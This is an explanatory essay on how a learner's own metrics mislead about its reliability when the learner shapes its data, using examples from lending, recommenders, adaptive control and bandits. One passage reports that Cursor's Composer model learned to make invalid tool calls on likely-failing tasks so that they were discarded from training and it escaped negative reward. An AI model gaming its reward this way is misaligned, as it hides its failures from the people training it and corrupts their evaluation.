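# Why a learner's own metrics can mislead about its reliability when it shapes its data

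## What are a learner's own signals, and how does a learner shape its data?

Machine learning fits computer programs to data so that they predict or decide well on new cases. In the textbook form, the data are collected before training begins. For example, someone gathers a large set of labelled photographs, trains a classifier on part of it and tests the classifier on the rest. The classifier's answers don't change the photographs, so its test score estimates how well it will do on further photographs of the same kind.

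Many learning systems lack this independence. A video recommender collects reactions only to the videos it showed, and a lender sees repayment only on the loans it granted. *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* (2021), an Interconnects blog post on deployed models, pointed out that any model that strongly affects its users changes the data on which it and other models will later train. Yet the people who run such a system mostly judge its progress by its own signals, meaning numbers computed from the learner's own data, outputs or estimates, and these can look good even when the learner is wrong.

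### The feedback loop

A policy, written π, is the rule a learner uses to choose its actions. A thermostat's policy might be to switch the furnace on below 19 degrees. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022) calls this reaction to the present temperature control feedback. A smart thermostat that also retunes its policy from months of its own temperature records adds behavioural feedback, because its current policy reflects data collected under earlier policies and shapes the data that later policies will learn from. Behavioural feedback is the loop that matters for a learner's metrics.

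Suppose a robot carries parcels across a hospital by one of two routes, a corridor that normally takes 40 seconds or a detour that takes 90. The robot keeps the average time of its recorded trips on each route, and its policy is to take the route with the lower average. On the first day it tries both. The corridor floor is wet from mopping, so the robot slips and the trip takes 180 seconds. For the next trip, the policy compares 180 with 90 and picks the detour, which takes 91 seconds. The robot records that time, and the update moves the detour's average to 90.5 and leaves the corridor's at 180, so the policy keeps picking the detour. After a month the log holds hundreds of detour trips and one corridor trip.

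*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on live use. Cursor deploys a version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases the result, as often as every five hours. It works this quickly partly to keep the data on-policy, which means that the data come from the same model that is being trained.

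Six signals are common in such systems. Loss, which training reduces, is the penalty for wrong outputs. Prediction error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome. Reward is the score a system receives after an action, such as minus the number of seconds a delivery took. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best fixed alternative in hindsight. Confidence is the probability a system assigns to its own answer. Win rate is the share of games a system wins, often against earlier versions of itself.

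The robot's signals look excellent. It predicts its trip times to within about a second, and its reward is steady. It loses 50 seconds on every delivery, but the regret it calculates from its own estimates is zero, because by those estimates the corridor takes twice as long as the detour.

### The measured and the wanted average

Let θ stand for everything about the learner that training can change, z for one record, and m(θ, z) for the value of some metric on that record. Two averages are easy to confuse:

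- the measured average, M(θ) = the mean of m(θ, z) over records z drawn from D(θ);
- the wanted average, W(θ) = the mean of m(θ, z) over cases z drawn from Q.

D(θ) is the distribution of the records that arise when learner θ is running. Q is the distribution of the conditions in which people will rely on the system. The notation D(θ) follows *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which contrasts it with the single fixed distribution D of ordinary supervised learning. With the photographs, D does not depend on θ and Q is the same as D, so a test score estimates both averages.

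For the robot, let m be the prediction error in seconds. Then M(θ) is about 1. Suppose building work closes the detour for half of next month's trips. On those trips the robot predicts 180 seconds but takes 40, an error of 140, so W(θ) is about 70.

A learner's metrics can be accurate even when D depends on θ. If people go on using a system exactly as before, and every outcome is recorded correctly, then Q equals D(θ) and the measured average is correct. For example, the robot does predict its trips to within a second as long as the detour stays open. The metrics mislead only if there is another problem, which can come from gaps in the data, the rule used to gather the data, or the learner's effect on the outcomes.

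### Records that lack the relevant cases

Coverage is how far the data include the situations and actions for which people will later rely on the learner. A bank has poor coverage of the applicants it refuses because it never sees whether they would have repaid. A test on the available data therefore measures a model's error only among accepted applicants, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains. More data of this sort does not solve the problem, because two populations can leave identical records even if their refused applicants would have repaid at very different rates. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that such records do not determine the average loss over the whole target population without further assumptions.

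Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give a small example of how badly a model can go wrong when its own predictions determine whose outcomes enter the log. Suppose every applicant would repay. Nine in ten belong to a large group and one in ten to a small one. The model has a single parameter θ between 0 and a maximum B. It gives the small group a repayment probability of σ(θ) and the large group σ(−θ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), so it can raise one forecast only by lowering the other. If all outcomes were logged, the best choice would be θ = 0, which gives everybody a forecast of one half. But any positive θ puts the large group below the threshold for a loan. The log then contains only small-group borrowers, all of whom repaid, and retraining on it drives θ to B.

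If B is 4 and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the average loss is 0.018 on the log but 3.62 over all applicants, even though the applicants never changed. Setting θ = 0 would give an average loss of 0.69 over all applicants. The model's rigid form makes the example extreme. If each group had a separate parameter, the log would contain no information about the large group.

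A hospital study shows a similar reversal in real data, although doctors, not the model, chose whom to test. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from emergency patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a patient with the bad outcome gets a higher risk score than a patient without it. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among the catheterised patients, but 0.381 to 0.478 among the far more numerous untested patients, which is below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

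The proposed explanation is that a patient with a normal-looking ECG gets the invasive test only when something else, such as symptoms or a blood marker, worries the doctor. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG is therefore associated with hidden disease, and a model that learns this link ranks the untested patients backwards. The two groups are not quite comparable, because the outcome was a stent or bypass operation in one and a major cardiac event within 30 days in the other. Still, the AUC among the untested also fell to 0.38 in a simulation with the same outcome for everybody and exactly known probabilities.

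A learner's own actions can create such gaps. Cursor's model Composer calls tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded every training example that contained an invalid call. Jackson and colleagues report that the model learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for them. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

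### Sampling rules that bias the estimates

Even an option that does appear in the log can have a misleading average. Suppose that a trip through some corridor goes smoothly, scoring 1, or badly, scoring 0, with equal chances, so that the true average is 0.5. A robot tries the corridor once, goes back for one more trip if the first went smoothly, and otherwise never returns. Half of such robots end up with an average of 0, a quarter with 0.5 and a quarter with 1. The expected average is 0.375, though every single record is correct. (Pooling the trips of many such robots would give 0.5 again, since the lucky ones make twice as many trips, but one robot has only its own.)

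*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that averages run low in this way under a broad class of rules that favour whatever has done well so far. When an option's average is too high by luck, the learner samples it more and the average falls back towards the true value. When the average is too low, the learner samples the option less, so the error tends to remain. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that the bias can be positive when the learner also uses the data to choose when to stop and which option to report. For example, with two such corridors and one trip through each, the better of the two scores averages 0.75.

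The distortion in recommendation logs can be large. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a public dataset from a video platform that occasionally replaced a recommended video with a random one. It compares the two kinds of record for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. The mean watch ratio, roughly the share of a video's length that a user watched, was 0.336 in the recommender's log and 0.133 for the random insertions. Every user and video appears in both records, so the gap comes from which user saw which video, how often and in what context. Rankings were less distorted: across 38 content categories, the rank correlation between the two logs was 0.78, and seven of the top ten categories were the same. The recommender's log would therefore be good enough for a rough ordering of the categories, but it would overstate how much people watch by a factor of two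 and a half.

### Learners that alter the outcome

A forecast can also change what it forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that judges an applicant risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the borrower defaults, the prediction is logged as correct. Retraining can settle at performative stability, where the predictor best fits the data that its own deployment produces. Similarly, the hospital porters might notice that the robot never uses the corridor and start to store beds there. By the end of the month, a trip through it could really take 180 seconds, as the robot had wrongly estimated on the second day.

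Such cases lack ground truth, a correct answer or outcome fixed independently of the learner. An example of ground truth is the label "cat" on a photograph shown to a classifier. The borrower's default doesn't qualify, because a different forecast might have led to a different outcome.

Human ratings can also change with the learner's behavior. In an experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people trained a virtual dog by rating each of its moves on a slider. The experimenters scripted the dog to behave badly, passably or well in the first two episodes, then compared the ratings for a test move in the last episode. People were more likely to rate the move positively if the dog had behaved badly before. As a learner improves, its ratings for an action may therefore fall even though the action is as good as before.

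### Why a held-out part of the log does not help

The usual safeguard against an inflated score is to set aside a random part of the data before training and test on it. This catches a model that has memorised its training examples. But the held-out part comes from the same distribution as the rest, so the average over it estimates M(θ), not W(θ).

If a log has no corridor trips, no random fifth of it has any. If a robot gave up on an option after bad luck, a random half of its records for that option has the same low expected average as the whole. And if a high interest rate pushed a borrower into default, that default is just as misleading in the test part as in the training part. (A hold-out does remove the luck involved in picking a winner, provided that the trials followed a fixed plan and the picking used only the other part.)

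Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021) explain how this affects comparisons between models in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*. If the deployed recommender favours popular items, the log is full of reactions to popular items, and the held-out test overrates any new model that also favours them. Asking users to rate randomly chosen items avoids this bias, but few businesses will ask that much patience of their users. Another remedy is to reweight the records using their propensities, the known probabilities with which the system chose the recorded actions.

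Test data from an outside source are also not enough on their own when the system has to act. A recording of an expert driver doesn't depend on the model under test, but an offline test scores the model in situations the expert got into. On the road, the model meets situations that its own steering brings about, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. For a driver, Q itself depends on θ. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found in simulation that two models with identical prediction error on recorded drives could differ dramatically in how well they drove. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison with 82 models on harder routes. Two error measures that had looked promising in 2018 correlated with the overall driving score at only 0.22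 and 0.56.

Better offline measures exist. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between newer safety-aware offline scores and simulated driving performance, across only eight methods. It suggests that the remaining gap comes from small deviations that build up into failures.

### Reliability and rare conditions

Reliability is continued acceptable performance over a long period, including in rare and changed conditions. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) tie any claim of reliability to a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence. They treat average benchmark accuracy as a measure of capability only. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an average gives a harmless formatting slip the same weight as a deleted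 file. They keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide the danger of a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

If a system always fails under a condition that arises in one step out of 10,000, those failures lower its average success rate by only a hundredth of a percentage point. If the condition occurs at random, a log of 10,000 steps has a 37% chance of not containing it.

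A record without failures can be weak evidence of reliability. If failures occur independently with probability p per hour, the chance of n hours without one is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% only once n exceeds about 3/p. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Supporting that rate from experience alone would take about three billion hours without such an error. Recorded driving has the same weakness. Aich and colleagues describe it as almost entirely uneventful, so the average loss over it mostly measures performance on quiet roads.

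All these figures depend on rare conditions appearing in the record as often as they will in use. A learner that avoids a condition can reduce its frequency in the record to zero, and then no record is long enough. The robot could run for ten years with a prediction error of one second throughout, and still predict 180 seconds on the morning the builders close the detour.

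## How can prediction error stay small while the learned model is wrong?

A controller can be as wrong about a process it acts on at every step as the hospital robot is about a corridor it no longer enters. Engineers know this problem from adaptive control, where a controller steers a process using a model that it estimates at the same time.

Let x be the number of degrees by which a chemical reactor is above its target temperature, and u the heating over the next minute, which is negative when the controller cools. One minute later the deviation is

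x' = ax + bu, with a = 1.1 and b = 0.5.

The reaction gives off heat, so without control a deviation grows by 10% a minute. The controller isn't given the values of a and b. It starts with the cautious rule u = −x, which gives x' = (1.1 − 0.5)x = 0.6x. The number in front of x is the loop factor, and deviations shrink toward zero as long as it lies between −1 and 1.

Because u is always −x, every record in the log gives the same equation, a − b = 0.6. The model a = 0.7, b = 0.1 satisfies it too, so its predictions are identical to those of the true model, however long the log gets. (If random disturbances also push the temperature around, both models miss by the same amount every minute.)

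The controller now uses this wrong model to cancel deviations in a single step with the rule u = −kx. The required gain is k = a/b, which is 2.2 for the true process but 7 for the wrong model. Under the wrong model, a gain of 7 would make the loop factor zero, but the real loop factor is 1.1 − 0.5 × 7 = −2.4. The loop is therefore unstable, and a deviation of 1 degree becomes −2.4, then 5.8, −13.8 and 33 degrees.

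Processes with many states and inputs have the same problem. In *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026) point out that if a process has matrices A and B and the controller applies a fixed feedback u = Kx, the next state depends on A and B only through the sum A + BK. *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018) calls estimating this sum closed-loop identification, and notes that an observer of the states can't learn more about A and B than this sum.

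### Persistent excitation

The missing ingredient is variation in the inputs. Let φ_i be the vector of quantities that multiply the unknown parameters at step i. For the reactor, φ_i = (x_i, u_i) and the parameters are θ = (a, b). The data are persistently exciting if there are a window length N and a number α > 0 such that, for every starting step k,

φ_k φ_kᵀ + … + φ_(k+N−1) φ_(k+N−1)ᵀ ≥ αI,

where I is the identity matrix. The inequality means that for every direction v of length 1, the sum of (φ_iᵀv)² over the window is at least α. In other words, whichever way one changes the parameters, some prediction in every window changes noticeably.

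Under u = −x, the reactor's vectors all have the form (x, −x), so the sum is zero for v = (1, 1)/√2. The wrong model's error lies in this direction, because its a and b are both too low by 0.4. If the controller adds a small varying signal e, so that u = −x + e, the wrong model's predictions are off by 0.4e and the log then contains evidence against it.

Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence*, explain what this means for recursive least squares, a standard method that updates its estimates with each new record. On noise-free data from a linear process, persistent excitation makes the estimates converge to the true parameters, but the prediction error goes to zero with or without it. In their simulation, a process with six unknown parameters received an input made of two sine waves. Each sine wave can determine two parameters,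 so the input needed three, and the estimates did not reach the true values. They did converge when random noise was added to the input.

The requirement is weaker when there are only a few candidate models. If the only candidates for the reactor were the true model and a = 0.9, b = 0.5, data collected under the rule u = −x would distinguish them, because the loop factors would be 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. *High Effort, Low Gain* (2025) gives a similar example, but shows that with a continuum of candidates, if the data lack persistent excitation, some wrong model always produces the same trajectory as the true one.

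Newer methods still depend on this condition. Some controllers compute their actions directly from recorded trajectories, without a model. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that these recordings need a persistently exciting input or must meet an equivalent rank condition. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reports that when the model is a neural network, its weights can stay wrong, or even drift without limit, while an aircraft follows its course closely. *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (2026) warns against treating small tracking errors as proof that the parameters are correct, especially for large models that learn from limited data.

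### Parameter drift and bursting

A wrong model that doesn't change may do no harm for years. But most adaptive controllers keep updating their estimates to follow changes in the process. Hovd and Bitmead, in *Directional Leakage and Parameter Drift*, describe the usual cycle. The estimates quickly reach the set of models that explain the data about equally well. Measurement noise then pushes them along this set, which is called parameter drift, and the prediction error stays small because every model in the set fits. Eventually the estimates come close to a model in which the input has almost no effect. The controller compensates with violent inputs and the output swings wildly, which is called a burst. These swings provide informative data, so the estimates jump back to reasonable values, the process settles and the drift starts again.

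Suppose the reactor controller keeps to u = −x and updates its estimates in the background. The estimates can drift anywhere along the line a − b = 0.6. At b = 0.1 the gain for the one-step rule is 7, and at b = 0.01 it is 61. The real reactor is stable only for gains between 0.2 and 4.2, so switching to the one-step rule with an estimate of b between zero and 0.19 would cause an accident. The switch would also produce data that correct the model. One noise-free minute at gain 7 gives a second equation, a − 7b = −2.4, which together with the first yields a = 1.1 and b = 0.5.

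Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, showed that several well-known estimation algorithms can behave this way. España and Praly (1993), in *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems*, credit it as the first paper to show that disturbances can cause abrupt, explosive transients in adaptive systems even though their signals stay bounded. Anderson attributed these bursts to a lack of persistent excitation, but España and Praly found that they can also occur when excitation is persistent but weak compared with the disturbance.

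Åström's slides *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* give a small example. The true process has next output y' = 1.5y + 0.9 + u, and the target for y is 1. The controller's model, y' = θy + u, omits the constant 0.9, and the controller sets u = −θy + 1. The system can settle at θ = 2.4, where the output is on target and the prediction error is zero, although the estimate should be 1.5. The true loop factor is then 1.5 − 2.4 = −0.9, close to the edge of instability. With Åström's other settings, a constant above about 0.95 makes this equilibrium unstable, and a simulation of the unstable case shows calm stretches interrupted by bursts.

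España and Praly studied essentially the same system. In their simulations, the system settled on the target when the target was larger than the constant disturbance, and could burst when the target was smaller. Many regulators must hold a deviation near zero, where the excitation is weakest.

Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) proved in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* that estimates can drift even when signals are persistently exciting and updates are arbitrarily slow. This happens if too much of the signal's energy lies at frequencies where unmodelled dynamics reverse the effect of the updates.

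### How small a disturbance is enough?

Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved that no level of disturbance is safe. The proof covers any algorithm that finds the right parameters when the data are persistently exciting and fit a linear model exactly, which is about the minimum requirement for an estimator.

Let θ* be the true parameters, θ₀ any wrong ones, and δ any limit on the disturbance, however small. Suppose the inputs are varied but so weak that the predictions from θ* and θ₀ never differ by more than δ. If the disturbance equals that difference at each moment, the outputs fit θ₀ perfectly, so the algorithm converges to θ₀ and its error falls to zero. If the inputs then grow in the direction in which θ₀ and θ* disagree, the error jumps, and the sequence can start again.

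For the reactor, the true and wrong models' predictions differ by 0.4(x + u). While x + u stays within ±0.025, a disturbance of at most 0.01 degrees can make the reactor look exactly like the wrong model. Once x + u reaches 10, the wrong model's prediction is off by 4 degrees. With a disturbance ten times smaller, the burst would be just as large, but the inputs before it would have to be weaker and the quiet phase longer. The size of the worst burst depends on how large the inputs can get and how far apart the permitted parameter values are.

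This is a worst case, since the disturbance has to make the data fit a particular wrong model, and ordinary random noise would not do that. But a simple disturbance can. In Tsakalis's simulation, it was proportional to the output, up to a limit, as a neglected feedback effect in the process might be. For 85 time units the target moved only slightly, and the estimates drifted to values that made the loop unstable. Then the target rose to 1 for 15 time units and the disturbance vanished. The output burst at the start of each 15-unit period, and the bursts did not die away over the run.

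### Average and peak error

The theory of adaptive control had mostly offered guarantees about root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. Tsakalis objects that such a guarantee permits bursts of large error. If a controller makes 9,999 errors of 0.01 degrees and one of 10 degrees, its root-mean-square error is about 0.1 degrees, a hundredth of the worst error. Making the quiet phases four times as long lowers this to about 0.05 degrees, so the controller seems to have improved even though the bursts are as large as before.

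Tsakalis therefore uses the limit superior of the error, which is roughly the largest error that keeps recurring however long one waits. In the example it is 10 throughout. This measure ignores early errors, as it should for a controller that is still learning, but quiet periods don't lower it if large errors keep returning. In practice one can record only the largest error so far, which is also low before the first burst.

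Åström describes a case in which even the average squared error is unreliable. When measurement noise enters a system's coefficients through its estimates, the output can have a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. If the noise in the coefficients is strong enough, the output's variance is infinite. The average squared error then never settles, so a record of small errors is weak evidence of what the average will be next year.

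### Remedies and what they cost

The direct remedy is a probing signal, like the e above, but it disturbs the process that the controller is meant to keep steady. Suppose the reactor suffers random disturbances with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the controller adds random probing with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance of the temperature rises by 0.25%, but separating b = 0.5 from b = 0.1 by two standard errors takes about 2,500 minutes. With probing ten times as strong, it takes 25 minutes, but the variance rises by 25%.

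Prediction error may be small because the data are uninformative. Oveissi and Goel show that some earlier schemes, which reduce probing as the error falls, can therefore stop probing just when it is needed. They instead tie the probing's strength to the estimator's covariance matrix, which shrinks in a given direction only when data about that direction arrive. The strength is proportional to p^β, where p is the matrix's largest eigenvalue and β is between 0 and 1. They prove that the probing then fades to zero while the estimates still converge, but the proof assumes a stable process with constant parameters. The covariance in this scheme never grows, so if the process changed years later, the probing would not resume.

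Probing is also less effective in some systems than in others. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, studied a system whose sensor measures a weighted sum of two states. Strong probing raised the information about the unknown parameter nearly a thousandfold, but the information still fell towards zero as the weight on one of the states grew.

A dead zone stops the updates whenever the error is below a threshold, so that noise can't move the estimates. The designer has to know how large the disturbances get and accept errors up to a size that depends on the threshold. In Tsakalis's simulation, a dead zone made the bursts considerably smaller, but the error in the periods with a target of 1 rose to nearly 2. Dead zones also don't protect against bursts when the process itself changes. During a quiet phase, the true parameters can move in a direction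 that the data don't cover. The error then stays at zero until the inputs change, when a burst occurs.

One can also restrict the estimates to a range known to contain the true values. For the reactor, a lower bound of 0.2 on b would rule out the dangerous part of the line a − b = 0.6. But setting such bounds takes prior knowledge, and wide bounds limit the size of a burst without preventing it. Tsakalis tested a refinement that keeps narrowing the range by excluding values inconsistent with the data. After an initial transient, this kept the bursts small without the dead zone's lasting error. The method requires a valid limit on the disturbance at every instant and a process that doesn't change.

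Another method, leakage, constantly pulls the estimates towards reference values. This biases them, and España and Praly cite a system that began to burst only after leakage was added. Hovd and Bitmead apply the pull only in directions that the data do not determine, which stopped the drift in their simulations without worsening the fit. In those directions, the estimate is the reference value the designer chose, so it is stable but not necessarily right.

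### When wrong parameters do no harm

A controller needs correct parameters only as far as its actions depend on them. For the one-step rule, only the ratio a/b matters. Suppose the reactor controller always uses the gain k computed from its current model. The model then predicts that every deviation will vanish in one step, apart from random disturbances. If the deviations do vanish, a − kb must be zero, so k = a/b is the right gain, whatever the model's separate values for a and b. A wrong gain would cause prediction errors.

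This changes once the objective also penalises heating and cooling. Suppose the controller minimises the average of x² + 0.103u². For the wrong model a = 0.7, b = 0.1, the best gain is then 1, which is the rule u = −x that the controller already uses. So the controller keeps this rule, and its predictions stay accurate. The best gain for the real reactor is 1.69, but the model gives a lower one because it understates the effect of cooling. As a result, the average stays 24% higher than necessary for as long as the controller runs.

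*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) turns this distinction into a general condition. Controller identifiability holds if every small model error that is undetectable from data collected under the optimal feedback also leaves that feedback unchanged. For processes close to a known model, regret over T steps (the extra cost relative to the optimal controller) can then grow as slowly as log T. If the condition fails, no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T. When all inputs carry a cost and the state matrix A is invertible, the condition holds only if the data under optimal feedback identify every unknown parameter.

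Vignola and colleagues show that this requirement is weaker when the objective penalizes only variation in the state, not the inputs. The controller then has to know in which directions the inputs push the state, but not how strongly. They simulated a cart that balances a pole, where these directions follow from the pole's length. Over 700,000 steps, regret grew slowly for a learner that knew the directions and visibly faster for one that had to estimate them. Even the learner that knew the directions began with a short phase of random probing, and it had a safe controller to fall back on.

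The model's error is also harmless only while the objective stays the same. The model a = 2.2, b = 1 has the same ratio as the true reactor, so it gives the perfect one-step rule and predicts perfectly under that rule. If energy then becomes expensive and the controller has to minimise the average of x² + u², this model leads to a gain of 1.84 instead of 0.96, which makes that average 45% higher than the optimum.

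## Why do some of a learner's mistakes correct themselves while others persist?

The reactor controller gets data about the same process at every step. Many learners instead choose between separate options and see only the result of the one they pick, as the hospital robot does with its two routes. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. In each round, the learner picks one of K options, or arms, and sees its reward. Rewards from option k are random, with a fixed true mean μ_k that the learner doesn't know. The usual estimate of μ_k is the sample mean, the average of the rewards recorded from option k so far.

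The simplest policy, called greedy, tries every option once and then always picks the one with the best sample mean. The robot is greedy, so what happens to an error depends on whether it makes a route look too slow or too fast. After one slip, the robot rated the corridor 140 seconds too slow, and a month later it still did. Suppose instead that the first corridor trip takes the normal 40 seconds and that, by a fluke, the robot gets through the detour in 20. It takes the detour again, needs 90 seconds, and the detour's average rises to 55. The robot then switches to the corridor. The detour's average is still 35 seconds too low, but after that one trip the error no longer affects the robot's choice.

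### The hot stove effect

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this asymmetry between overrated and underrated options the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and from then on avoids cold ones too.

Suppose an option gives a reward of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss with equal chance, and the learner tries it a second time only after a win. The true mean is 0. After a win, the second try halves the expected overestimate, from 1 to 0.5. After a loss there is no second try, so the underestimate remains 1. The expected recorded average is therefore (0.5 − 1)/2 = −0.25.

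Giving the option more chances doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the alternative is a safe option that always pays 0, and the learner keeps trying the risky option until its average falls below 0, then drops it for good. If wins and losses are equally likely, the average is certain to fall below 0 eventually. The recorded average at that point is −0.57 in expectation, which is further from the truth than before.

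That error loses nothing, because both options average 0. But suppose the risky option wins 60% of the time, so its true mean is 0.2. Two thirds of learners still drop it eventually, and after that they miss out on an average of 0.2 per round. In each of their logs the risky option has a negative average, so the safe one looks like the right choice. If the risky option wins only 40% of the time, every learner finds that it is worse and drops it, after five tries on average.

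Denrell and March conclude that learning from experience is biased against risky and novel options, and that people and organisations can therefore look risk-averse without disliking risk. Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but it also makes a learner persist longer with bad options. In the example, a learner that waited until losses outnumbered wins by five would abandon the good version of the risky option 13% of the time instead of 67%, but would need 25 tries on average, instead of five, to give up the bad version.

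The effect can appear even if the learner doesn't avoid an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the first two rewards average +1, the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, the expected final average is −2/3, because one extra sample dilutes the bad start much less than ten would. Overall, the expected final average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative average. The bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the rewards and fades as samples accumulate.

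After one failure, a language model can also avoid options it has never tried. In *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), agents played text games with unfamiliar rules, including one in which players combine ingredients to make gems. An agent built on Claude Opus 5 used EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's prompt after each attempt. When one combination failed, EvoTest added a rule to avoid many others, including one that would have succeeded. This is one case from a log, and the scores don't show that such rules always hurt. With Kimi K3, the learning gain was 16.9 points when the agent kept the full record of earlier attempts and 1.8 with EvoTest. With Opus 5, the gains were closer, at 11.4 and 9.4, and EvoTest had the higher average score.

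### When are averages too low?

Nie, Tian, Taylor and Zou prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that averages run low whenever the rule for picking options meets two conditions:

- Exploit: if the rule picks option k in some situation, it would also pick k if k's average were higher and everything else were the same, including the number of times the learner has tried k.
- Independence of irrelevant options: when the rule doesn't pick k, the results from k have no influence on which other option it picks.

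Then, after any fixed number of rounds, each option k's expected sample mean is at most its true mean μ_k. The two are equal only if the number of times the learner tries k doesn't depend on k's own results. With two options, the first condition is enough.

The proof first fixes the results the other options would give and any random numbers the rule uses, so that the number of tries k gets depends only on k's own results. Among all rules that satisfy Exploit, take one that maximizes k's expected average, and suppose it doesn't always give k the same number of tries. Then there must be two histories of k that first differ at some try and lead to different numbers of tries. By Exploit, the better history gets more tries.

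At that point, the worse history has an average below μ_k, the better history has an average above μ_k, or both. In the first case, more tries would raise the average, and in the second, fewer tries would keep it higher. Either change is compatible with Exploit and would raise the expected average, which contradicts the assumption that it was already as high as possible. The highest expected average therefore belongs to a rule that always gives k the same number of tries. That average is unbiased, so any other rule must give an expected average below μ_k.

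The theorem applies to the greedy policy and also to three methods that explore: ε-greedy, which picks at random in a small share of rounds; lil' UCB, which gives a bonus to options with few tries; and Thompson sampling, which picks according to random draws from its posterior distribution. How much these methods explore an option still depends on that option's results.

The bias can be as large as the difference the learner is trying to detect. In simulations with two options whose true means were 1.0 and 0.75, the bias after 16 rounds was between −0.25 and −0.32, depending on the method. With the greedy policy, it was still −0.2 after 1,000 rounds. In another simulation, which used lil' UCB, the bias of the best option quickly approached zero because the method kept choosing it.

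A greedy learner can also underrate the better option more than the worse one. Suppose two options succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and the learner tries each once, then repeats whichever did better, choosing the first if they tie. Their observed success rates will average 0.864 and 0.792, so the expected difference between them is 0.072 instead of 0.1.

The bias is only a tendency in any single log. When Nie and colleagues ran four methods on five options for 100 rounds, three or more of the five averages were too low in 59% to 74% of runs, depending on the method. If each average were independently as likely to be too high as too low, the figure would be 50%.

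### Stopping, reporting and reading a dashboard

The theorem concerns an option and a time that the analyst fixes in advance. In practice, people often stop an experiment when the results look good and then report the winner. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo therefore warn, in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, that the earlier paper's title could mislead practitioners. They consider what would change if one result from option k had been higher and all others the same. They call sampling optimistic if the learner would try k more often, stopping optimistic if the experiment would end sooner, and choosing optimistic if the analyst would be more likely to report k. On its own, optimistic sampling biases k's average down, while optimistic stopping or choosing biases it up.

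For an option fixed in advance, the size of the bias is

E[average of k] − μ_k = −Cov(average of k, N_k) / E[N_k],

where N_k is the number of times the learner has tried k when the experiment ends. In the example with one or two tries, the covariance is 0.375 and the expected number of tries is 1.5, which gives −0.25 again. Optimistic stopping reverses the sign, because high averages then come with short records. Suppose a shop tests a sales pitch that works on 10% of customers and ends the test at the first sale. The expected success rate in its record is 26%.

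When optimistic sampling, stopping and choosing occur together, the overall bias can be positive or negative. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo prove that it is positive for lil' UCB, a method that stops searching once one option has received a large enough share of the tries. That option's average is too high in expectation. Nie and colleagues also note that the current leader tends to be overrated, which is compatible with their theorem because different options lead in different runs.

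A small dashboard can show both biases at once. Suppose it lists two options, each of which pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, so the true mean of each is 0. The learner tries both once and then retries whichever paid more, or the first option if they tied. The expected average is −0.125 for each option, but the higher of the two averages, which a manager would quote, is +0.375 in expectation.

On a dashboard, the average for a given option is likely to be somewhat low if the learner decided how often to try it, while the average for the reported winner is likely to be high. If the winner does worse after the company adopts it everywhere, the option itself may not have changed. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) describes another source of bias, called rewinding. An analyst who goes back to the date when an option's average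 peaked and quotes that figure will also overrate the option.

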